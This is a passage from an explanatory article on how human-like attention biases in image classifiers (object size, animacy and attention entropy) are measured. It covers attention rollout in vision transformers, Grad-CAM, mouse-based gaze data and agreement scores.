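# Human-like attention biases in image classifiers: measuring object size, animacy and attention entropy

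## Image classifiers, human gaze and the three biases

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph a label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". To find out how a classifier arrives at its label, researchers often convert some of its internal numbers into an attention map, a grid of numbers showing how much weight the model gives each part of the image. They can then compare the map with a record of where people looked in the same photograph. People look at some parts of a photograph more than others in consistent ways, which psychologists call biases, and researchers can compute some of these biases from a model's map just as they do from a human one.

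Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, measured three human-like attention biases in image classifiers: how attention divides between large and small objects, how it divides between living creatures and inanimate things, and how widely it spreads over the image. Knights trained a copy of a standard Google classifier on maps of human gaze, then compared it with the original and with a control model trained on gaze maps paired with the wrong photographs. Knights argues more broadly that if a model has human-like biases, people can interpret what it does using the psychology that already explains human gaze.

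### How a classifier processes an image

A colour photograph of 224×224 pixels is a list of about 150,000 numbers. A classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers and outputs one score per category. The category with the highest score is the predicted label. ImageNet, the field's standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million training images. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that govern each layer, until the scores agree with the labels.

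A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies banks of small filters to an image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and produces a grid showing where in the image that pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to those grids. A value in an early layer depends on a small area of the photograph, and a single value depends on most of the photograph only after many layers. A CNN does not store or compute a number for how much its representation of one part of the image depends on another part.

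The vision transformer (ViT) has millions of such numbers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the transformer, a design that was already standard for text, and fed it square patches of an image in place of words. Their ViT-B/16, the model that Knights used, works as follows. ("B" stands for the "Base" size, with 86 million parameters, and 16 for the width of a patch in pixels.)

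The model divides a 224×224 image into a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. It converts each patch into a vector of 768 numbers and adds a learned code for the patch's position, because the network would otherwise have no information about where the patch was in the image. It also includes one extra vector that belongs to no patch, the CLS token (short for "classification"), so 197 vectors enter the first of 12 layers.

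Each layer has an attention step, in which the vectors exchange information, and a feed-forward step, which transforms every vector separately. In the attention step the model computes three shorter vectors from each of the 197: a query, a key and a value. The weight that element *i* places on element *j* depends on how well the query of *i* matches the key of *j*:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

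Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in ViT-B/16. Each element's weights are positive and sum to one. The model then uses these weights to average all the values and adds the result to element *i*'s existing vector.

A ViT runs this calculation several times in parallel in each layer, in units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each head produces a table of 197×197 attention weights, so a single photograph produces 144 tables and about 5.6 million weights. After the last layer, the final classification step uses only the CLS token, so most attention maps of a ViT are meant to estimate how much each patch contributed to that token. Attention rollout, for instance, does this by multiplying the tables together across layers. There are different ways of reducing 5.6 million weights to 196 values, one per patch, and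 they can give different maps.

The word "weights" is ambiguous in this literature. A model computes attention weights separately for each image, using parameters that are also called weights and stay fixed once training ends. When Knights describes fine-tuning the "self-attention weights" (training them further in a finished model), Knights means the parameters.

The two designs differ from the early layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance across the image over which each attention head gathers information. Some heads in the lowest layers drew on most of the image, others stayed local, and the distance grew with depth. A CNN's lowest layers cannot draw on most of the image, because their filters fix the range in advance.

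### Two meanings of "attention"

Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. In psychology, the idea goes back at least to Donald Broadbent's 1958 filter model, which the review *From Cognition to Computation* (2024) describes as a bottleneck that lets only some incoming information through for further processing. Theeuwes (2026), in *35+ years of the additional singleton task*, took a common two-stage version of the theory as the starting point for a long series of experiments. In this theory, an early stage covers the whole visual field at once, without capacity limits. A later stage can handle only one or a few items at a time, so attending to one thing means leaving something else for later or missing it.

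Nothing in a ViT is scarce in that sense. All 196 patches go through all 12 layers at the same resolution and with the same amount of computation, whatever weight they receive. The weights compete because they must sum to one, and this is probably what makes them resemble human attention. But a patch that gets almost no weight from the CLS token still has its own vector updated in every layer, and it may reach the CLS token indirectly through other patches. Lindsay concludes that self-attention (this kind of weighting, in which the elements of one input draw on each other) has more to do with building a good encoding of the input than with selection under limited resources. It also has no obvious top-down component through which a goal would steer the selection.

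Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, go further and call "attention" a misnomer. They argue that because the weights come from the match between queries and keys, each attention step pulls similar patches towards each other, much as human vision groups similar shapes into a single figure. They tested this on five families of vision transformer, using images of simple shapes in alternating rows that differed in one feature, such as hue or orientation. For each layer they computed the difference between the average responses to the two groups, divided by their sum. In the ViT-B/16 this index stayed above 0.2 at every layer and for every feature, where zero would mean no grouping. They then showed the models displays with one odd item out, which a person would notice at once. The attention steps generally responded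 more strongly to the other items or to the background than to the odd one.

This is good evidence that the attention step differs from human selection. It is weaker evidence about attention maps, because Mehrani and Tsotsos chose to measure the output of each attention step, leaving out the CLS token. A map traced back from the CLS token could still fall on the places that people look at. Knights accepts the difference in mechanism, writing that the ViT's parallel design does not natively support the serial, capacity-limited attention of humans. The bias measurements compare where attention ends up in the model and in people.

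### Gaze as a stand-in for human attention

Researchers can't observe a person's attention directly, so they record eye movements. Only the fovea, a small region of the retina, gives high-resolution vision, and people move their eyes about three times a second to point it at what they want to inspect, as *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* explains. The brief rests between movements are called fixations. Lindsay treats eye movements as a sign of where attention is because choosing where to point the fovea means choosing where to use a limited resource. Researchers pool the fixations of many viewers and smooth them to produce a fixation density map, the human counterpart of a model's attention map.

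*The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* notes that researchers often use "gaze behavior", "overt attention" and "attention" interchangeably. But people can attend to a place without looking at it, which psychologists call covert attention. Theeuwes therefore argues that an eye movement to a location shows that attention went there, but the absence of one does not show that attention stayed away. In one experiment he reviews, macaques searched for a target while a conspicuous distractor was also on the screen. Their eyes went straight to the target, but recordings from V4, a visual area of the brain, showed a heightened response at the distractor's location, followed about 150 milliseconds later by suppression. A fixation map of those trials would have shown no fixations on the distractor.

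People can also look at something without consciously seeing it. In *Using virtual reality to induce multi-trial inattentional blindness*, Hirschhorn, Biderman and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments in which 60 people took a virtual bus ride and were paid to keep track of one bee among three. The bees flew in front of bus stops that displayed pictures. Participants' gaze fell on the pictures for seconds at a time, but in most trials they did not consciously see them, even though the experimenters asked about the pictures after every trial. Their attention was presumably at the pictures' location but on the bee. This matters for bias measurements because they assign a fixation to whatever object covers that spot in the photograph.

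Comparisons between classifiers and human gaze are also loose because where people look depends on their task. In a classic demonstration by Alfred Yarbus, people's eye movements over the same painting changed when they had to estimate the ages of the people in it or remember their clothes. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) asked a model that handles both images and text to mark the places it would examine when searching for a given object, in 2,474 photographs that contained the object. The model's maps correlated at 0.73 on average with the gaze of people searching for the object, and at 0.15 with the gaze of people viewing the same photographs freely. The maps were identical in both comparisons, so the gap comes from the people. An image therefore has no single human attention map, and people who are just looking around are not an obvious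 match for a classifier, whose only task is to name what is in the photograph.

Fixations are still the best record of human attention available at scale. They are adequate for the modest purpose of describing which kinds of things draw people's eyes under stated viewing conditions.

### The three biases

Size bias is a systematic difference between the attention given to large and to small objects. Its sign can depend on how attention is measured. A bus that fills half the photograph will usually have a larger attention share (the fraction of the whole map that falls on it) than a bird in the corner, because it covers more area. But the bird may well have the higher attention density, the measure Knights used, which is the share divided by the object's area.

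Animacy bias means paying more attention to people and animals than to inanimate objects in the same image. Comparing them within one image is fairer because photographs of a crowd and an empty kitchen, for example, differ in much besides animacy. Knights follows psychologists who attribute the preference to an evolved priority for living things.

Attention entropy measures how widely a map spreads. If the values *p* of the map sum to one, its Shannon entropy is

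$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

in bits. A map with all its weight on a single cell has an entropy of zero, one that divides its weight equally among four cells has two bits, and each doubling of the number of equal cells adds one more. The bias in question is a tendency towards low entropy, or concentration, which Knights calls attention sparsity.

Psychologists have documented many other preferences, such as looking at faces, at the middle of the image and at whatever another person is looking at. Knights chose object size, animacy and attention entropy because there is good psychological evidence for these biases and because they can be measured directly using the outlines of objects that come with the photographs.

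### Why measure named biases

Researchers usually compare a model's map with a human one using a single similarity score, often a correlation. This score measures how close the two maps are but not how they differ, and it can miss a large difference altogether. For example, adding the same positive constant to every cell of a model's map makes the map flatter and raises its entropy, but does not change its correlation with the human map.

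In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four systems to caption photographs and compared the systems' attention with the gaze of 49 people on 200 images. Two systems wrote their captions with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words one at a time, and two with a transformer. The LSTM systems were more human-like in where they attended, reaching 81 to 89 per cent of the agreement that people show with each other, compared with 47 to 74 per cent for the transformer systems. But the LSTM systems' attention maps were diffuse and changed less between two captioning tasks than people's gaze did, while the transformer systems came closer to the sharpness of human attention. Although these systems wrote captions rather than classifying images, the same calculations apply to any attention map.

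Identifying a specific bias can also suggest how to correct it. Knights cites the texture bias of CNNs, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated in 2018. CNNs trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people go by shape. Knowing this, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images with altered textures, an experiment that a low overall similarity to humans would hardly have suggested. The resulting models relied more on shape and coped better with distorted images.

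Each named bias is an average over thousands of images, so it can also miss differences in individual images. A model could match the human average for animacy and still focus on the wrong person in every photograph. Both kinds of measurement are needed, and Knights reports them both.

### The interpretability claim

Knights starts from the concern that image models are entering high-stakes settings, where it matters how they reach their decisions as well as how often they are right. Knights argues that a model becomes more interpretable if it acquires recognisable human biases, because its attention maps can then be "understood via the same psychological constructs that explain human gaze".

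The argument is roughly that psychology has well-tested concepts to explain why people look where they do, and a model's attention map shows the same regularities. Someone who knows the psychology can therefore use it to understand the map and, through the map, the model. For example, an observer who sees attention weight gather on a dog rather than the sofa behind it can already explain the pattern, and has some idea of what to expect in the next photograph.

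Most of the difficulty with Knights's claim is in the words "through the map". Lindsay warns, citing work on language models, that attention weights do not always explain a model's behaviour as one would expect. Researchers who study explanations therefore distinguish plausibility, how reasonable an explanation looks to people, from faithfulness, how well it reflects what produced the output. Human-like biases make a map more plausible almost by definition. Knights's claim also needs them to bear on faithfulness, and showing that the map has come to resemble human gaze is not enough to establish that.

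## How attention maps are made and compared

To compare a classifier with people, researchers need an attention map from the model, a fixation density map from the people, and a score for how well the two match. There are several ways to produce each, and the choice affects the measured biases, sometimes considerably. Knights used attention rollout for the ViT, cursor movements in place of eye movements, and five agreement scores.

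### Attention rollout step by step

By the last layer of a transformer, each patch's vector contains information from many other patches. A large attention weight on the vector for the top-left patch therefore doesn't show that the model is using the top-left corner of the photograph. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. The paper worked with text, but the procedure is the same for image patches. Knights preferred rollout to a map of the last layer alone because it covers all the layers.

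For one photograph and the ViT-B/16, the steps are:

1. Average the tables of the 12 heads in each layer. This leaves one 197×197 table, *W*, per layer.
2. Add the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It represents the residual connection, the part of the design that adds the result of each attention step to the vector that was already there.
3. Divide each row by its sum, so that it adds up to one again. The result is *A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*.
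4. Multiply the 12 matrices together, from the first layer to the last.
5. Take the row that belongs to the CLS token and drop the CLS token's weight on itself. This leaves 196 values, one per patch.
6. Arrange the values in a 14×14 grid and enlarge it to 224×224 pixels, blending neighbouring values to fill the gaps.
7. Rescale the map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.

A model with two layers and three elements (the CLS token and two patches) is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that the averaged weights in the first layer are those on the left below. Steps 2 and 3 turn them into the matrix on the right:

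$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row and column belong to the CLS token, the second to patch 1 and the third to patch 2. In the second layer, only the CLS token's row matters for the final map. If there are two heads, with CLS rows of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), their average is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Adding the identity and renormalising gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Multiplying this row by the first layer's matrix gives the rollout:

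$$(0.6,\; 0.3,\; 0.1)\,A_1 = (0.42,\; 0.31,\; 0.27)$$

In the second layer alone, patch 1 has three times the weight of patch 2. In the rollout they are almost equal, because patch 1's vector already included a large contribution from patch 2. Patch 2's rollout weight of 0.27 is made up of 0.12 that comes through patch 1, 0.09 that comes directly from patch 2, and 0.06 that had reached the CLS token in the first layer.

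The last step, rescaling, can greatly change how a map looks. Here it would turn 0.31 and 0.27 into 1 and 0. The effect is smaller with 196 patches, but rescaling always subtracts the lowest value from the whole map, which makes a fairly even map look more selective. Rescaling doesn't change the map's correlation with human gaze, but it does change the map's entropy and the attention density of each object.

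### What rollout leaves out

Rollout uses the attention weights but not the value vectors that the model averages with them. A patch with a high weight and a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the CLS token, and two patches with opposite value vectors can cancel out, but rollout counts all these patches at full weight. It also ignores the feed-forward steps, which can strengthen or erase information after attention has added it to a vector.

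Another simplification is that rollout always gives attention and the residual connection equal weight, although the attention step in a real layer may change a vector a lot or hardly at all. Multiplying out 12 such matrices produces 4,096 equally weighted terms, one for each way of choosing either attention or the residual connection at every layer. About 61 per cent of these terms involve five, six or seven attention steps, whatever the model or the image. Repeated multiplication also tends to make the rows of the matrix more alike, so the CLS token's row can end up resembling any other row.

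*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrices encode, not for how the model's vectors evolve. Abnar and Zuidema also urge caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions.

They tested rollout on a small transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by replacing the words one at a time with a placeholder and recording the effect on the probability of the correct answer. The average rank correlation with these importance scores was 0.29 for the CLS token's raw attention weights in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. On a second model, which judged the sentiment of sentences, they measured importance with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. How closely rollout tracks importance seems to depend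 on the model and the task, and neither test involved images.

Rollout also does not depend on the predicted class. If a photograph shows a dog next to a bicycle, the same rollout map is used to explain why the model said "dog" and why it gave "bicycle" a high score. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes this limitation but still treats rollout as a close reflection of how a ViT works, because the model itself uses the attention matrices to pass information from the patches to the CLS token. This is a fair argument for using rollout to describe where information could have come from, but a weaker one for using it to describe what decided the label.

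### Grad-CAM, gradients and built-in attention

A CNN has no attention weights to multiply, so researchers most often use Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017. It starts from feature maps, the grids that the last convolutional layer produces. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023) used a network with 2,048 of these maps, each 14×14.

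The user picks a class *c*, such as "lighthouse". For every cell of every feature map, the method computes a gradient, which is how much the score for that class would change if the value in the cell changed slightly. Averaging the gradients over a feature map gives that map a single importance weight. Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps *F* according to these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

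$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial F^k_{ij}} \qquad M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k F^k\Big)$$

Here *y* is the class score and *Z* is the number of cells in a feature map. *M* is a coarse grid showing which places counted in favour of the class. Researchers then enlarge it to the size of the photograph. The map depends on which class is chosen. Müller and colleagues always chose the correct class, even when the network had misclassified the image, for example by mistaking a lighthouse for an oil rig.

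Grad-CAM shows support for one class in a single late layer, while rollout shows the possible flow of information through all layers regardless of class. Knights used rollout for the ViT and Grad-CAM for the ResNet-50, a CNN, so any difference in how human-like the two networks' attention is could come from the networks or from the methods.

Other techniques compute gradients all the way back to the pixels. Guided backpropagation, for example, estimates how sensitive the output is to each pixel and filters the gradients along the way to reduce noise. Its maps show much finer detail than Grad-CAM's.

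*Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) calls all these methods passive because researchers apply them to a finished network that has no attention module of its own. In an active method, the network includes a module that learns to produce a mask and applies it to the image or an intermediate layer, and this mask is the attention map. Rollout is hard to classify as either because the attention weights are part of the network and affect its output, but the researcher chooses how to combine them into one map.

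### Different maps, different verdicts

Langlois and colleagues compared many combinations of network and method on the same 25 images. The networks included three CNNs of different ages (AlexNet, VGGNet and ResNet), the more recent EfficientNet and a ViT. They used six kinds of human map. Three came from existing eye-tracking experiments, and the other three came from thousands of online participants who rated how recognisable small patches of the images were, detected small shifts in the position of a dot, or reproduced a dot's position from memory. The researchers then extracted the component shared by the six human maps and correlated the model maps with it.

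Maps from guided backpropagation and its variants had an average correlation of 0.51 with this shared component, compared with 0.38 for active attention modules and 0.27 for Grad-CAM and its relatives. The highest correlation for any combination of network and method was 0.71, for AlexNet, one of the simplest networks, with a variant of guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM on the same network gave a low correlation, so whether AlexNet's attention appears similar to people's depends on the method used to map it.

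Across all combinations and six human measures, the type of method explained 35.9 per cent of the variance in human-likeness, the architecture 25.3 per cent and the training images 1.5 per cent. The exact percentages are probably unreliable, because there were so few images and the amount of blurring was tuned separately for each method. But a follow-up experiment suggests that the difference between the maps was real. People saw images for a fifth of a second through masks made from AlexNet's maps, and they recognised more when the mask came from the guided backpropagation variant than from Grad-CAM.

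In a ViT, each head's weights from the CLS token to the patches can also serve as a map, without any averaging or multiplication. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, examined such single-head maps in 36 small ViTs. They trained half on ImageNet with labels, as is usual for classifiers, and half with DINO, which needs no labels. In DINO, one copy of the network receives small and large crops of an image and learns to match the output of a second copy that receives only large crops.

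Yamamoto and colleagues showed the networks a 77-second video, frame by frame, and treated the peak of each head's attention map as its gaze position. They compared these positions with the gaze of 104 people, using 27 adults without autism as the standard. For each network they used the five best heads. The 12-layer DINO networks were the only group that did not differ significantly from the adults. The networks trained with labels had the same architecture, but their gaze positions were much further from those of the adults, and their attention was scattered over faces, bodies and other parts of the scene.

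Picking the best heads makes both kinds of network look more human than they are as a whole, so DINO's advantage still holds. That advantage was clearest in scenes with human characters. The DINO networks matched people's gaze less well in cartoons, and even less well in nature films.

Yamamoto and colleagues took 144 heads from the later layers of the 8-layer and 12-layer DINO networks and grouped them by the similarity of their maps. One group of 24 heads concentrated on faces, 92 heads covered whole figures with sharp outlines, and 28 attended mostly to the background. The face heads were closest to human gaze, but their attention was on faces about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the adults' gaze. The face heads also responded to the odd one out in artificial displays. Mehrani and Tsotsos had found little sign of this in vision transformers, and Yamamoto and colleagues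 point out that the earlier work used networks trained with labels.

This is a problem for rollout, which starts by averaging the heads. If a network's heads specialise in this way, the average combines human-like maps with maps of the background, so it may match human gaze poorly even if some heads match it well. Knights's ViT learned from labels, so its heads may not form such clear groups. But a rollout map that becomes more human-like could still reflect a small change in all the heads or a large change in a few.

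Using the last layer's raw weights instead can be misleading. In the 12-layer DINO networks, the typical head's attention matched human gaze most closely in layers 8 and 9, and less closely after that. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues find in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* that the last layer's CLS maps in networks like DINO often highlight areas with no object. They attribute this to the CLS token's role in summarising the entire image.

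### Eye movements and cursor movements

Researchers usually record gaze with an infrared eye tracker. In 2015 a laboratory model cost between $30,000 and $80,000, and each participant had to sit still in front of it, so most collections had a few hundred images and a few dozen viewers. In *SALICON*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2015) replaced the eye tracker with a computer mouse. The human maps in Knights's study come from their dataset, also called SALICON.

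The images come from COCO, Microsoft's collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined and named the objects. Participants saw each image sharp only around the cursor and increasingly blurred further away, in imitation of the fovea. At a visual angle of θ degrees from the cursor, the relative resolution was

$$R = \frac{2.5}{2.5 + \theta}$$

so it fell to a half at 2.5 degrees and to a third at 5 degrees. The instructions were to explore the image freely by moving the cursor to anything they wanted to look at. Jiang and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and collected data from 60 people for each of 10,000 images. They dropped the half of each person's samples in which the cursor was moving fastest, on the assumption that the slower half corresponded to fixations.

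These data are positions along the path of a moving cursor, and nobody had to click, though Knights calls them fixations in most places and "mouse-click approximations" in one. All the human biases Knights reports are therefore biases in where people moved a mouse.

*Saliency Revisited* (Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) tested how closely the cursor follows the eye, using 700 images that had both mouse and eye-tracking data. Each eye-tracked viewer's map overlapped with the combined map of the other viewers at 0.54 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The same figure for online mouse users was 0.43. Data from 90 mouse users predicted the gaze maps less well than data from 15 eye-tracked viewers, and there was little to gain from having more than 40 or 50 mouse users. More mouse data would therefore not close the gap, which suggests that the cursor differs from the eye systematically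 and not just through noise.

Eye tracking and mouse tracking ranked types of image content in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.94. But eye-tracked viewers attended more to faces than to moving things, and mouse users did the reverse. Eye-tracked viewers also favoured text and emotional expressions, while mouse users favoured things to touch, taste or operate. If the same is true of SALICON, its maps may understate how strongly faces attract human gaze, which would affect the measured animacy bias. Tavakoli and colleagues conclude that mouse data are acceptable for training a model to predict gaze but less reliable for evaluating one, and Knights used them for both purposes.

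### Pooling and blurring

To make the fixation density maps, Knights put each image's points on a 224×224 grid and replaced each point with a Gaussian, a round bump that falls off smoothly, with a standard deviation (σ) of 15 pixels. Knights then summed the Gaussians and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1.

Such a hill is about 35 pixels wide at half its height, or roughly a sixth of the image, which is much wider than a small object. COCO usually defines a small object as one that covers less than 1,024 square pixels, or 32×32, in the original photograph. When Knights resizes a 640×480 photograph to 224×224, a square of that size shrinks to about 11×15 pixels. If someone looks at exactly the middle of it, only about 11 per cent of the hill falls on the object, and the rest falls on its surroundings. The blurring must therefore weaken any human preference for small objects, except where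 several of them lie close together. The model's map is also coarse, with each patch larger than such an object.

Other groups blur and pool fixations differently. Müller and colleagues gave each fixation a radius of two degrees of visual angle, roughly the area the fovea covers, and gave longer fixations more weight. In their main analysis, people who looked around more also had more weight, though weighting everyone equally made no noteworthy difference. In *Vision Transformer attention alignment with human visual perception in aesthetic object evaluation*, the human heat map is the average of one map per viewer. Langlois and colleagues chose, for each method, the amount of blurring that brought the model's maps closest to the human ones. This is a fair way to compare sharp maps with smooth ones, but it hides any difference in how concentrated they are.

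### The viewer's task

SALICON's participants looked at images freely, whereas a classifier has to assign each image to a category. Müller and colleagues tested how much the human task matters. Twenty-five people sorted 60 images into six categories: two that depended on a single object (lighthouse, windmill), two indoor scenes (office, dining room) and two landscapes (desert, wheat field). In the first round, the researchers simply tracked the participants' eyes. In the second, they asked participants to look deliberately at the areas that mattered most for the decision, and in the third, to outline the most relevant area. The researchers compared all three kinds of human map with Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-152, a CNN.

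The two eye-movement tasks gave similar maps. The drawings differed from these and were on the whole closer to the CNN's maps, with a correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.28 for spontaneous gaze. One reason was that people looked at things irrelevant to the category, such as boats near a lighthouse, which rarely appeared in the drawings. For landscapes, however, some people outlined all of the sand and others an arbitrary patch, so the drawings were not a very reliable standard either.

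In Langlois and colleagues' data, fixation maps from free viewing, object search and a search for conspicuous things correlated with each other at 0.72 to 0.86, which is closer agreement than Zhang's comparison of search and free viewing suggests. The gap between tasks seems to depend on the images and on what people have to find. It is smallest when one obvious object attracts everybody. Free viewing is a reasonable choice for Knights's purposes because the psychological evidence for a preference for animals or small objects is about what draws people's eyes in general.

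### Agreement scores

Knights scored the match between model and human maps using five measures that are standard in gaze prediction research. In the table, the human map is the reference.

| Score | How it works | No better than chance | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation (CC) | Measures how closely the values of the two maps rise and fall together across pixels | 0 | 1 |
| Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) | Rescales the model's map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages it over the points where people looked | 0 | No fixed maximum |
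| AUC-Judd | Gives the probability that a point where people looked has a higher value in the model's map than a point where they did not | 0.5 | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | Adds up *h* log(*h*/*m*) over all pixels, where *h* and *m* are the human and model values after each map has been scaled to sum to one | No fixed value | 0 |
| Similarity (SIM) | Scales both maps to sum to one and adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel | No fixed value | 1 |

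AUC-Judd depends only on the order of the values in the model's map, so a map that gives slightly higher values to the places where people looked can score the same as one that gives them much higher values. KL divergence heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no weight to a place where people looked. Adding a constant to the model's map changes KL and SIM but not the other three scores.

The scores also overlap a good deal. Tavakoli and colleagues compared how the scores rank images and found three clusters: NSS and the AUC scores, CC and SIM, and KL and a less common measure. An improvement on all five is therefore better evidence than an improvement on one, but the five results are not independent.

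Two scores can lead to different conclusions about the same maps. Alongside the correlation, Müller and colleagues computed a Dice score, which measures the overlap between the most heavily weighted 5 per cent of each map. For spontaneous gaze and Grad-CAM, the Dice score was 0.40 for images with a single key object and 0.13 for landscapes, while the correlations were 0.31 and 0.30. The CNN's peaks of attention were therefore more human-like for objects than for landscapes, but its maps as a whole were about equally human-like for both.

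An agreement score also needs a human ceiling, the level of agreement that people reach with each other. Without one, it is hard to say whether a correlation of 0.5 is good. To calculate the ceiling, Knights correlated pairs of participants' maps and averaged the results for each image, while Tavakoli and colleagues compared each participant with all the others combined.

The pairwise figure is much lower because both maps in a pair are noisy, so a model that exceeds it isn't necessarily more human-like than a person. If two participants' maps correlate at 0.3 on average, and their deviations from the typical pattern are independent, a model that captured the typical pattern exactly would correlate at about 0.98 with the pooled map of 60 people. Knights sensibly used the pairwise figure to separate images on which people agree from images on which they don't, but it isn't the highest score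 a model could reach.

### Centre bias

People tend to look at the middle of an image. Jiang and colleagues say this is because photographers put the subject there, the experimental set-up encourages it, and the middle is a convenient place from which to view the rest. In their laboratory sessions, the cursor also jumped to the middle whenever a new image appeared. The mouse and eye-tracking data did not differ significantly in average distance from the centre, so SALICON has a centre bias much like that of ordinary gaze data.

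An attention map that is just a blob in the middle of the frame, the same for every photograph, will agree with human gaze to some extent. It covers many of the points where people looked, which raises NSS and AUC-Judd. Like most human maps, it is high in the middle and low near the edges, which raises the correlation and SIM and lowers the KL divergence. A model can therefore improve on all five of Knights's scores by shifting its attention towards the middle, without responding to anything in the image.

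Centre bias in people's gaze can also make a CNN look less human-like. In the landscapes that Müller and colleagues used, people's gaze drifted to the centre even when nothing informative was there, which was arguably a less useful place to look. The Grad-CAM maps showed no such tendency.

The usual remedy is a variant called shuffled AUC, which replaces the points where nobody looked with points where people looked in other photographs. These are also mostly near the middle, so a central blob scores about 0.5, the level of chance. However, a model also gets less credit for attending to the middle when the subject is there. Jiang and colleagues and Tavakoli and colleagues used this score, but Knights did not. Knights's shuffled control partly controls for the same bias, because a model trained on gaze maps from the wrong images can still learn to favour the middle.

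### What a single score cannot distinguish

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues point out that low similarity between a model's map and a human one has at least three possible explanations. The model may use unsuitable parts of the image, the method that produced the map may misrepresent which parts the model uses, or people may be wrong about which parts matter. The similarity score alone can't distinguish between these explanations. High similarity is ambiguous too, because different biases can produce it.

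The invented example below takes an equal-sized patch from each of four things in a photograph. The small animal happens to be in the middle of the frame. People favour animals and small things about equally. Model A responds only to whether something is an animal, Model B only to whether it is small, and Model C only to whether it is in the middle.

| Patch | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
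|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small animal (in the middle) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Large animal | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Small object | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Large object | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with people | | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Models A and B have the same score. The other four measures also give them equal values, because their maps differ only in swapping two patches that people looked at equally. Model C has the highest correlation of the three, although it has no information about animals or size.

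Measuring the animacy and size biases separately distinguishes Model A from Model B. Model A gives animals 0.20 more attention than objects on average and shows no difference between small and large things, while Model B shows a 0.20 difference by size and none by animacy. But these measurements don't reveal that Model C favours the centre of the image. It gives both animals and small things 0.10 more attention than their counterparts only because the small animal is in the middle. Averaging over thousands of photographs would remove this effect only if animals and small objects were no more likely than other things to appear near the centre. If photographers tend to put people and animals there, a model with only a centre bias will seem to have an animacy bias as well. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare objects at similar distances from the centre.

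## Object size

Whether people and classifiers favour large or small objects depends on how one measures attention. Eye-movement researchers have mostly compared total attention per object and found that people look more at large objects. Knights compared attention per pixel and found that people favour small objects, while the standard ViT very slightly favours large ones.

### Attention share and attention density

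Take an attention map whose values *p* sum to one, and an object that covers a set of pixels *R* with an area of *A* pixels. The object's attention share and density are then as follows, with a factor of 10,000 that Knights adds to make the densities easier to read:

$$\text{share} = \sum_{i \in R} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{density} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{\text{share}}{A}$$

A map of 224×224 pixels has 50,176 of them. Suppose that a bus covers 10,000 pixels and gets 30 per cent of the attention, while a bird covers 200 pixels and gets 1.5 per cent:

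| | Area (pixels) | Share | Density | Share on a uniform map | Density on a uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 10,000 | 0.300 | 0.30 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| Bird | 200 | 0.015 | 0.75 | 0.004 | 0.199 |

The bus gets 20 times the smaller object's share of attention, but its density is lower, at 0.30 compared with 0.75. A uniform map, which spreads attention evenly over the image, gives every object a density of 0.199 regardless of size, so a higher density means that an object gets more attention than its area alone would give it. Share has no such fixed baseline. On a uniform map, the bus's share would be 50 times the smaller object's, so a ratio of 20 to 1 is lower than its size alone would produce.

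The relation between the two measures is easier to see if share grows as some power *b* of area:

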